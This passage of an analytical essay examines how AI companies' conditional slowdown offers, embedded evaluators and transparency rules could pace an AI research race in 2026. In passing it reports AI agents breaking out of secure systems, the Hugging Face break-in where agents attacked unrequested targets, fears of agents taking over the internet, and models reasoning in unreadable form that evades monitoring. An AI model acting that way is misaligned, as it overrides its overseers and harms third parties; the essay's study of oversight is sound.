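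Their main case is the American hunt for Soviet missile submarines. In the 1960s the United States could track these submarines and kept this secret, because the ability was unique and the Soviets might learn to evade it. A spy ring led by John Walker told them anyway. The Soviets then built longer-range missiles and kept their submarines closer to home, where they could protect them.

By the 1980s the Americans had regained some of the ability and began to discuss it publicly, including in testimony to Congress. They believed the Soviets would struggle to build quieter submarines even if they knew about the problem. In *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities* (2021), an International Security podcast, Austin Long recalls a former official explaining that the Americans wanted to show the Soviets a mountain too high to climb. Long thinks this was fairly effective. But the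 Soviet Union had many other problems in the 1980s, so it's hard to say how much the publicity contributed.

A state can also show what a weapon does while hiding how it works. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) describes how the United States let the Soviets learn that its stealth aircraft were effective and reportedly fed them false information about the technology. In 1988 the CIA had no evidence that the Soviets had found a countermeasure. Holmes (2020, *Article Review 145*) thinks that such partial disclosure is generally the sensible course, and that China practices it with its new warships.

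Some disclosures are meant to make a rival work harder. In *Selective Disclosure*, Mahnken describes how a state can reveal just enough about a new weapon to make competitors spend money on defences against something they only partly understand. A government that knows this has reason to distrust whatever its rival chooses to reveal, because the disclosure may be meant to frighten or mislead it while the most important capabilities stay hidden.

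### Where the comparison with AI companies fails

Revealing a wide gap is less likely to calm an AI race than an arms race, because a lead in AI can speed up the leader's research and widen the gap further. Missiles don't help a country build more missiles, so although the Soviet Union was far behind in 1961, America's lead didn't speed up American production.

AI companies are more open about their plans than the Soviet Union was. OpenAI's published target date for an automated AI researcher is the kind of information McNamara said he had lacked. But the date probably won't reassure OpenAI's rivals, because OpenAI plans to go faster. Knowing a rival's intentions prevents unnecessary racing only when those intentions are less ambitious than others feared.

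Carnegie and Carson's findings depend on a rule that states can break, but no rule limits how much AI may speed up research. Publishing a speedup therefore doesn't expose a violation, so it can't make companies doubt that others are complying. Their argument applies better to voluntary safety commitments, especially those that a company may relax if its competitors relax theirs.

Private talks are also harder for companies than they were for the diplomats of 1898, partly because of competition law and partly because a company preparing to sell shares has to tell investors about its business.

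The trade-off between monitoring and security applies best to AI. States fear that inspectors will help an enemy attack them, while companies mostly fear that inspectors will help a competitor copy them. A competitor that saw how a company automated its research might be able to do the same within months, whereas a country that sees a rival's battleship still has to build its own. Anthropic redacted METR's evidence because of this risk of copying. If states threatened to sabotage each other's AI projects as a deterrent, inspections would also show them what to attack.

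## Slowdown offers that depend on seeing what rivals do

In 2026, several leaders of AI companies said they would slow down if their rivals did too. For such an offer to work, the companies would have to agree on what triggers the slowdown and who must join, and each would need a way to check that the others had slowed. The first offers specified almost none of this. By December, OpenAI and Anthropic were discussing which numbers to use.

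### From Davos to the June report

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei both said they would favour a pause if all the other developers paused. Neither said what would trigger a pause or how anyone would check that the others had paused. Because the offer required every other developer to pause, a single refusal would release them from it.

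Since 2023 Anthropic's safety policy had committed it to pause training if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards, whatever its rivals were doing. In February it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. This made its restraint depend more on others, and rivals could no longer count on it to stop first.

Anthropic's June report on self-improving AI contained a more specific offer. The company wrote "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" as long as every rival close to the frontier could show that it had done so too (quoted in Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). That covers far fewer companies than the Davos offer. Anthropic wanted these companies to come from more than one country, stop under the same conditions and check that the others had stopped. It added that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it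 and who decides, but it didn't propose answers.

"We expect" is also weaker than "we will". But Fortune reported that Anthropic was urging an industry-wide pause, so someone who read only the news coverage could have thought the company had gone much further than it had.

Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), an older proposal, fills in most of the missing details. If a model fails a safety test for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops work on it and notifies the other developers, who stop work on similar models. They investigate the danger and resume once they meet agreed safety thresholds. In the loosest version, each developer decides for itself whether to pause, under public pressure. In a stricter one, a single auditor tests everyone's models, and all the developers pause if any model fails. In the strictest, the law requires the tests and the pause. Rivals need to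 see each other's test results, but a research speedup plays no part in the scheme.

### The employees' letter

The people who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI research. They didn't ask any company to slow down. As The Decoder put it, they wanted the ability to hit the brakes if needed. They could sign without agreeing on when to slow down, and many of them disagreed about that.

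Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 signatures the day after publication. According to a tally he reproduces from the first evening, 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and DeepMind. The percentages are rough because the staff totals come from LinkedIn. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, but Mowshowitz found SpaceX's AI business conspicuously missing.

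Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, and Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios. In its endorsement, OpenAI wrote that AI might one day speed up the development of frontier models so much that the world would need to pace it. This suggests that the research speedup itself would trigger the slowdown, although OpenAI didn't say how large the speedup would have to be.

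Jason Wolfe, an OpenAI employee who signed, wanted developers to begin by being more open about training, their use of internal models and the pace of progress, since voters and officials can't make decisions without that information. But he thought transparency alone wouldn't solve an international race, and he wanted governments to start work now on ways to verify a slowdown.

Nate Soares of MIRI found the letter too soft. Its signatories wrote that society might need time to address "emerging risks". Soares suspected that readers would take this to mean models breaking out of secure systems, as OpenAI's had just done, while some signatories meant AI that could replace humanity. Mowshowitz agrees that the wording is ambiguous and thinks it had to be to attract so many signatories. But the ambiguity would cause trouble later, because someone worried about breakouts might accept a pause of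 a few weeks while engineers improved security, while someone worried about superintelligence might not want to resume for years.

### Amodei's two essays

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) proposed a plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and gave two reasons for acting now. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build it. The second was the Hugging Face break-in, in which a group of agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that a more capable group of agents could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months.

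Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about alignment. He believes that an extra year or two now, spent on alignment, could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
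2. Frontier developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked AI progress. They would need government support, because some of this coordination is legally difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, which doesn't slow anything down, but the other steps depend on it. Outsiders usually can't see whether a company has stopped a training run or just moved the chips to another one, but an evaluator inside the company can. Amodei compares these evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks.

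Parekh (2026) reports in *‘All Together Now’ in AI* that Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk had all publicly backed the call by that night. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that most developers use, had come out against a slowdown two days earlier. The supporters had agreed to the general idea, but Leicht and Singer (2026) wrote a few days later in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* that the rest of the industry had barely engaged with the substance of Amodei's proposals.

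In his November essay, Amodei wanted a federal law to require risk assessments, outside testing and audits, and embedded evaluators. The law would also set a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement and give the government a way to control the pace of frontier AI development more generally.

The speed limit has an unusually clear trigger, which is the end of training for a model that advances the frontier. The developer then has to wait before using that model to improve later ones. Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic adopted only 14, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). He said the company might lengthen the wait over time. Anthropic's wait doesn't depend on what any rival does. To check it, a rival would need to know when a model had finished training and what staff did with it over the next two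 weeks, so this promise also relies on people inside the company.

Some critics consider the wait far too short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares Amodei's offer to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to about 85 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop.

In early December Amodei returned to something like his Davos position. *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reports that he would support a pause only if it was global, verifiable and included China. A week earlier he had called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". The two statements are consistent if he expects nobody to meet the condition. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026) reports that he questioned whether a joint halt could last and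 preferred measures such as national regulation, chip export controls and limits on distillation.

### What a limit would have to measure

Before companies could agree to slow down, they would need to agree on what "slow" means. Leicht suggests that a standard could limit how capable models become, how a company divides its computing power, or how much it spends on developing new models as opposed to running existing ones.

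Pachocki's November proposal would mainly limit capability. As Kaplan describes it, developers would adopt "common limits" based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and each would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone. No developer would have to stop immediately. Those behind could continue until they reached the limit, so they would catch up with a leader waiting there. Rivals would need to see that a company had stayed within the limit and, before it went further, that it had reached the safety milestone. Reaching the milestone is much harder to show, because researchers have no agreed measure of how well a company understands its models.

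Kaplan values loss as a research tool because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) summarises three problems he sees with using it as a limit. Loss doesn't capture what a model gains from reinforcement learning. A company can shift the number by changing how it trains a model or formats the test. A limit on loss could also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may be the more dangerous way to improve a model.

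The following figures from Kaplan's paper, as oaoage reports them, show how large the first problem is. The index measures overall capability.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

If OpenAI had promised not to go below a loss of 0.89, it could have built o3 but not GPT-4.5, even though o3 scored 12 points higher. Anthropic's models show the same problem. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130 and 140.

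OpenAI and Anthropic also each measure loss with their own code. They can compare how quickly their curves are falling, but a loss of 0.89 at one company doesn't mean the same as 0.89 at the other. A common limit would therefore need a common test, probably one that an outsider runs.

Kaplan proposes combining several measures, including overall capability, a model's ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also wants to share data with OpenAI and other developers. Measuring the research speedup would help show when a limit was needed, but companies would still need other evidence that everyone was respecting it.

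Training a frontier model takes large data centres, which seems to make computing power easier to watch, but Kaplan writes that public estimates of the computing power used to train Claude models have typically been too high. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations, so President Biden's 2023 order, which applied above that number, would have missed them. Better algorithms have produced most of the recent progress, so a company could also obey a strict limit on computing power and keep improving its models.

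Outsiders' overestimates of Anthropic's training runs could fuel racing too, because a rival that thinks Anthropic needed enormous runs to get ahead may feel it has to match them. Kaplan's correction might relieve some of that pressure, but it could also lead smaller companies to think they can afford to compete.

Anthropic's figures on its computing power could help show whether it had slowed. When it published them in September, Anthropic wrote that it would expect them to shift if the industry coordinated on pacing, so a rival that saw no change after an agreement would have reason to be suspicious. But the figures would have to cover every model, as OpenAI's August restrictions showed.

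Embedded evaluators are supposed to confirm such numbers. METR's autumn assessment shows how much rivals might learn from them. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the published version, but METR was free to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether important findings relied on the missing evidence. METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. If evaluators with inside access can't be sure how fast a company is moving, an agreement to move at some fraction of today's speed would lead to repeated disputes. Evaluators could answer simpler questions with more confidence, such as whether a particular training run had started.

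### What governments have said

The companies also need governments to take part. Leicht and Singer argue that the American government would have to remove legal barriers to coordination, write the agreed standard into law so that nobody could defect, and then promote it abroad. President Trump has shown no interest, and Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Republicans in Congress have followed Trump's lead. Democrats, who take control of both houses in January, may pass a bill, but the White House might not welcome it.

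The US government has already shown that it can hold models back. Parekh notes that in June it took Anthropic's best models off the market for 20 days. Fortune (2026) reports that the removal was to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI also had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials found that it had similar capabilities. These measures affected who could use the models but didn't require either company to slow its research.

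Beijing also rejected the September call. China's Foreign Ministry described it as "fearmongering", and many Chinese commentators suspected its real purpose was to hold China back. Singer thinks Beijing's position could change if Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models.

The two governments have cooperated on a smaller scale. In his November essay, Amodei praised the White House for setting up a hotline with China to report AI incidents. Each government could use it to learn of the other's accidents, but it wouldn't show whether the other was racing.

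Britain has proposed broader international rules. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham warned that AI could be close to improving itself without human direction. He wants countries to agree that humans must always keep control. The Prime Minister's Office says Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20, which includes the United States and China, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

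None of those subjects is a limit on the pace of AI development, so a government could probably sign the compact and race as hard as before. That may make the compact easier to negotiate, because no country would have to trust that another had stopped. Disclosure and independent checks could also provide some of the information that a later agreement on speed would need. But a report of an accident usually arrives after the event, and governments would need to learn about a rival's training runs much sooner.

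### Whether a slowdown would protect the leaders

Amodei's legislative plan was received coldly outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). Axios reported in December that David Sacks, who had accused Anthropic in 2025 of seeking rules that suited it, called the plan "regulatory capture".

In September, Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) had raised a related objection, pointing out that the company asking everyone to slow down was also winning the race. If every developer slows by the same proportion, the leader stays in front. Amodei presents this as an advantage, writing that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

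Other parts of his plan don't look like self-protection. Mowshowitz quotes him arguing that states should be free to pass stricter laws than the federal one, and that a company that follows the rules should still be liable for harm caused by its carelessness. A company trying to capture its regulator would normally oppose both. The waiting period also applies only to models that advance the frontier, so it restrains the leaders and gives followers time to catch up.

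A slowdown that made the leader lose its position would probably never start, because the leader would refuse to join. Some benefit to established companies may therefore be unavoidable. Karpf's question about who should set the pace is harder to answer, because a company that helps choose the measure could pick one that makes it look cautious or that restricts its rivals more than itself.

Critics are also suspicious because the companies want relief from competition law. American courts usually condemn an agreement between competitors to limit output without considering whether it had a good purpose. Felstead explains that the features that would make a pause effective, such as firm commitments, verification and penalties for defecting, would also help to prove an illegal agreement. The Supreme Court has rejected a safety defence before, when engineers claimed that competitive bidding would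 endanger the public.

In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request for an exemption a ruse. The lawyer Evan Miller thinks companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests (*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). But sharing safety research is much easier to defend than agreeing to stop. Felstead prefers a law requiring developers to stop when their models cross set thresholds, since obeying a law isn't a conspiracy. It would also address part of the complaint about capture, because elected officials would set the thresholds.

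### What a conditional promise costs

A company that promises to stop if everyone else does gives up nothing while others refuse. If it expects a joint pause to last six months and thinks there is a 5% chance that everyone will join, it is offering about nine days of delay on average. It wouldn't lose ground during the pause, because its rivals would have stopped too. Anthropic's 14-day wait, though short, is a bigger sacrifice because it applies after every frontier model and rivals can keep working.

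Slowdown offers can help even when they are easy to make. Felstead argues that no lab paused in 2023 because none could be confident that the others would follow. By mid-September 2026, the heads of four frontier developers had publicly supported slower development. If each had privately wanted to slow down but assumed that the others didn't, they now had some reason to doubt that assumption.

The offers would be more convincing if they were more specific. Suppose Anthropic named the rivals it was waiting for, the evaluator it would trust and the capability level at which it would stop. If those conditions were met, it would have trouble explaining why it was still training. With an offer as vague as the one in June, it could always say that the verification wasn't good enough.

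A rival that refuses to join a slowdown could gain from everyone else's restraint. Anthropic warned in June that pausing alone would only "change who the front-runner is", and that a slowdown could make everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up. Leicht thinks the risk would be almost as great as before if even one major developer stayed out.

A follower gains most from a leader's slowdown if it makes its own discoveries, since a follower that copies the leader would soon have less to copy. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei's answer on China is that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back. Amodei supports three bills to restrict China's access to advanced chips.

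Tighter chip controls might let American companies pause longer on their own, but they also make Beijing more suspicious of any joint slowdown. If China doesn't join, a pause can last only about as long as the American lead, which recent estimates put at months. If followers kept working at full speed, waiting 60 to 90 days after each new model could use up much of that lead after one or two models.

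## Proposals for who should see what, and when

A company that wants rivals to trust that it is slowing down has to show them evidence, which may also help or alarm them. Proposals for handling this range from making nearly all AI research public to sending one government a short confidential report.

### Opening almost all research to the public

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a scenario the group recommends rather than predicts. In it, the American and Chinese governments agree to slow AI down, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox, Daniel Kokotajlo listed "total research transparency" as the plan's second principle, after buying time. Anyone in the world would be able to see frontier projects' training code, experiments and algorithmic improvements almost as soon as they exist.

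Model weights and some of the training data would stay secret, even from companies' own staff. All frontier research would take place in special data centres, where American and Chinese monitors would make sure companies logged everything they did. Outsiders could buy computing time there and run experiments on half-trained models, as the companies' own researchers do.

To stop thieves from copying the weights, the plan limits the data leaving these centres to about 1 megabyte a second. That is about 86 gigabytes a day, which is plenty for code and reports. Copying out a hypothetical 2-terabyte model would take 23 days, even using the whole allowance.

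The group argues for this mainly to prevent bad decisions by governments and companies, rather than to affect racing. It worries about those decisions because nearly everyone who knows the latest results works for the companies that need regulating. If outside scientists could see the same evidence, they could find mistakes in a company's safety case, and officials would no longer depend on experts with a conflict of interest. The group also expects openness to make it harder to abuse power, for example by secretly training a model to serve one politician.

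It also predicts that total transparency would reduce racing. Today's reasoning models mostly write out their reasoning in words, so staff can check it for signs of deception. A company might get a stronger model by letting it reason in a form people can't read, and each company has some reason to work on this in case a rival does. With total transparency, every company could see that nobody else was seriously trying. A company that did try would make its own models harder to monitor, and its competitors would immediately share the benefit.

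The leader would lose the most under this plan, since it would give away the methods that keep it ahead. The group expects leading companies and much of the American government to oppose the plan for that reason. It also concedes that companies might avoid safety research that could embarrass them, because they couldn't hide the results.

The group compares total transparency with three alternatives.

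| Design | Who can see new research | What the public learns about safety cases | Share of algorithms likely to leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Everyone | Almost everything | about 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Researchers and American and Chinese auditors, who release redacted reports | Depends on the redactions | about 47% |
| Algorithmic security | Researchers and auditors who must stay on site and can't communicate with anyone outside | Nothing | about 14% |
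| Ban on large-scale AI research | Nobody, because there is none | No new safety cases to learn about | No new algorithms |

The percentages are very rough guesses, and the group says it has no expertise in security. If the guesses are about right, moving from filtered to total transparency would leak only another 20% of the algorithms, because researchers who go home at night already take ideas with them. A leader that can't stop this would give up less by publishing than it might think. Reducing the leak to 14% would require confining researchers to their workplace, which few companies could persuade their staff to accept.

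The plan's main protection against leaks is the agreement between the United States and China, which limits how many new algorithms anyone develops. Without it, total transparency would give the leader's methods to its rivals. The monitors would also see only the data centres they knew about, so a government with a hidden one could use about two-thirds of everyone else's discoveries and share none of its own.

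### Sharing internal models with rivals

A narrower proposal from 2026, called internal model transparency, would require a developer to let researchers at rival companies use a new model once the developer started using it in-house. Developers could still keep their code, data and methods to themselves.

The proposal illustrates the idea with school grades. In its example, Google DeepMind's Gemini gets an A for scientific research and a B− for coding, while Anthropic concentrates on coding. Anthropic raises Claude's coding to an A−, then uses that Claude to build a new one that gets an A+ for science. DeepMind loses in its own speciality because Anthropic had the better tool for AI research. The same could happen in any field, so no developer can safely neglect automated AI research.

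Under the proposal, DeepMind could use the A− Claude too. If DeepMind also had better scientific data, it could build a better science model than Anthropic could, and so gain the most from a tool Anthropic had paid for. Each developer would then have less reason to spend money on automating research and more reason to wait for someone else to do it. The author expects this to slow the frontier without a law requiring it.

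Some private gain would remain, however. In the example from Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, a firm's own progress raises its profit by twice as much as its rival's progress lowers it. With those numbers, a tool that speeds up both firms equally is still worth half as much to its builder as one it keeps to itself. Developers also sell their coding models, and the author acknowledges that this revenue would keep them investing.

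The author also admits that the rule would probably speed up total AI progress in the short term, by letting companies that had fallen behind back into the race. If the leader's models double the pace of research, a rival with nothing comparable could work up to twice as fast soon after it got access. The leader might take months to cut its spending on automation, if it did so at all. A later slowdown would then be harder to arrange because it would have to include more companies.

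Checking compliance would be fairly simple, since an inspector would only have to confirm that rivals were getting the same model that the developer's own staff used. A developer could still try to cheat by supplying a weakened version or charging an absurdly high price. If the rule worked, it would nearly eliminate the detection lag for new models, which should make pacing easier to sustain. But rivals could train their own models on the outputs of the shared model.

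Companies currently do the opposite. In August 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its models because OpenAI's staff were using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, before GPT-5 launched.

The rule could start with American companies alone, but then Chinese developers could keep automating research in private while closing some of the American lead. The author thinks China would probably join, because those who are behind gain the most. Washington seems unlikely to agree. In June it took Anthropic's best models off the market over export controls, and this rule would require it to make Anthropic share even stronger ones with Chinese competitors.

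Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, has suggested removing the leader's advantage without sharing anything new. In a thread quoted by Willison (2026), he argued that a company with the best model that wants a slowdown should make sure it can't use that model for its own frontier research. Anthropic's 14-day wait is a very mild version of this rule. Howard opposes slowing self-improvement and would rather open it up to everyone, so his suggestion is partly a test of whether Anthropic means what it says.

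### Evaluators and auditors inside the companies

Embedded evaluators see much more than they publish. They can check things that outsiders can't, because much of the risk arises before a model is finished. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a model's final version could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which began much earlier in development.

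Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in an early attempt at this kind of access, which led to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR sent the companies written questions about the agents they used internally, and lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers. A METR researcher who worked on the report later wrote that every question had to have an obvious link to a danger METR already had in mind, so the team couldn't ask a company to describe its training in detail just to see what the description revealed.

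All four companies told METR that they did not use designs that let a model reason in a form people can't read, an answer that could help calm a race. The AI Futures Project wants companies to be able to see whether their rivals use such designs. METR partly achieved this without exposing anyone's methods, but rivals have to trust that the companies answered truthfully.

By October, Anthropic had given METR much more access. Six METR employees were working in Anthropic's offices, using company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. The evaluators are supposed to see this material and publish conclusions the public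 can rely on.

Brinsa reports that, for its autumn assessment of Anthropic's research speedup, METR could see the date on which each model became available to most Anthropic employees, including models the company never released. If evaluators published such dates promptly, rivals would know when a new internal model had arrived without learning how to build it.

The published report omits much of what a rival would need to interpret METR's estimate. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists estimates of algorithmic progress, bottlenecks and forecasts among the evidence that METR saw but couldn't describe. Anthropic may well be right that these details would help its competitors, but without them a rival that reads "about twice as fast" can't tell whether Anthropic is about to hit a bottleneck or speed up again.

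Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it splits its computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion. That split was one of the figures most relevant to a pacing agreement.

Other critics doubt that METR could restrain Anthropic, whatever METR found. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and too many personal ties to the industry, and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. It took no payment for the autumn assessment, but it acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions. An American competitor might trust METR anyway, but the Chinese government has much less reason to trust a Californian nonprofit whose access depends on the company it is examining.

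OpenAI signed agreements with four outside groups on 16 November. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), one of the four, Apollo Research, will have six people inside the company for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so, and readers will at least know that something is missing.

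These first assessments cover whether OpenAI's models misbehave and whether its monitoring would catch them, not how fast its research is going. They could still affect racing if companies, like the players in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, respond more to a rival's caution than to its position in the race. But Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such work may achieve little if the findings have little influence on a company's decisions.

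Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have also agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The agreement implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls aren't due until 31 January 2027, so some auditors could start work a month before they know what standard to apply.

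Anthropic and OpenAI have both linked their new evaluators to the accord, so the deadline may have more effect on the other four companies. An audit can show whether a company follows its own safety rules, but it would have to cover more than that to help rivals judge whether the company was racing.

### What companies publish and what the law requires

The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, favours publication over confidential reports in most cases. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want companies to voluntarily share what they know about the science of AI progress, how well AI can do particular research tasks, and how far they have automated their own research. They want Congress to require companies to disclose only how they manage the risks of automated research, what has gone wrong, and what principles they train their models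 to follow.

They don't think this would help competitors much, because the leading American and Chinese companies probably already understand the general science. They would keep some breakthroughs private, especially ones that foreign companies don't know about. They also point out that publication used to be normal. In 2020, for example, OpenAI described the design and training of GPT-3 in detail.

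Their argument deals better with the risk that rivals will copy what they learn than with the risk that it will alarm them. A rival may understand exactly how AI speeds up research and still be alarmed to learn that a competitor's pace has doubled. Fist and colleagues argue that the public's interest in figures about particular companies outweighs commercial sensitivity, but they don't consider whether the figures might make rivals race harder.

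Existing law requires less than this. Under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, the largest developers have to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including risks from using their own models internally. They also have to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. These summaries are confidential, and the law doesn't require developers to include how much AI has sped up their research. If a company's research were going twice as fast as before, it would do what used to be six months of work between summaries.

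The European Union's AI Act makes developers of the most capable models assess serious risks and report serious incidents. Companies can sign a code of practice to show they comply, which includes the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities to consider. Signatories send detailed reports to the EU's AI Office and publish summaries only where necessary. The Act exempts research and development before a model goes on the market, so it's unclear how much it requires for a model that a company uses only in-house.

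Two bills in Congress would go further. According to Fist and colleagues, the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would have developers send the Department of Commerce regular confidential reports on the risks of internal use and report critical incidents within 72 hours. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June, would require a report when an internal model shows, unprompted, that it can substantially speed up or automate AI research. This second bill comes closest to a legal duty to disclose a speedup, but the duty would depend on what a model can do, and a report wouldn't necessarily reveal how much faster the company's research had become.

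### Telling one government in confidence

A confidential report keeps competitors from learning a company's methods and the press from reporting how much AI has sped up its research. But it can't reassure a foreign rival, because the rival can't read it.

A government told that AI is speeding up a lab's research may decide to race. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* describes the unreleased models inside American labs as "America's greatest technological advantage" and also as a serious vulnerability. An official who shared that view might respond by protecting the lab's secrets and helping it go faster.

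The choice of government department matters too. The Department of Commerce, which would receive the FRONTIER Act's reports, also runs the export controls on AI chips. Fist and colleagues want the department's AI testing centre to place staff inside frontier companies and advise on those controls. They also want American intelligence agencies to collect more information on Chinese developers, and the United States to extend its lead, which they think would buy time for safety and provide leverage in negotiations. These arrangements would make Beijing more likely to see confidential reporting as part of an effort to beat China.

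The model by Emery-Xu and colleagues gives another reason for doubt. A government that gets confidential reports from its own companies goes from knowing neither side's position to knowing only its own. In their basic model, that change never makes a race safer and often makes it more dangerous.

That model leaves out the best argument for confidential reports, which is that a government can use them to make its companies more careful. A government also needs to know what is happening inside its own labs to negotiate or enforce a slowdown. Both benefits depend on the government wanting caution, and Washington has sent mixed signals about that.

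Governments could avoid the problem by sharing the information only with each other. Under filtered transparency, American and Chinese auditors would work inside the same data centres. Fist and colleagues want an industry and government consortium to develop tools that would let rival governments check how chips are used without seeing the secrets on them. None of these tools is mature, and by some optimistic estimates barely 50 people worldwide are working on them. Until they are ready, each government will mostly have to rely on spying to check the other's claims.

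### Whether one company's disclosure draws out others

Most of these proposals need several developers to take part, so it matters whether one company can start the process alone. The "disclosure race" that Lü predicted in September has partly begun. Mowshowitz writes that Altman promised to let in embedded evaluators in response to the same promise from Anthropic, and Anthropic published its pretraining data after OpenAI published its. But Google and Meta have published nothing as detailed about how far they have automated their research. Anthropic and OpenAI have both told the public that they are worried about the pace of AI, so each looks bad if the other is more open. A company that hasn't said this risks less damage to its reputation by disclosing little.

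Companies can also weaken promises they make under this kind of pressure. In Mowshowitz's view, OpenAI's November agreements fall well short of the employee-level access that Altman had offered two months earlier. Google and OpenAI also fell short of an earlier promise to the Biden White House to publish reports on significant new models. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* reports that in 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published safety test results, and that OpenAI released GPT-4.1 with no safety report.

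Pressure to publish also doesn't make the figures comparable. Anthropic reported what share of its research AI leads, while OpenAI reported how many days of work its agents do for each day of human work. According to Lü, Anthropic accepts that the line between AI collaborating and AI leading is partly subjective, and that comparing labs would require a common method and outside verification. Until labs share a method, a company that feels it has to match a rival's disclosure can choose whichever number makes it look fastest.
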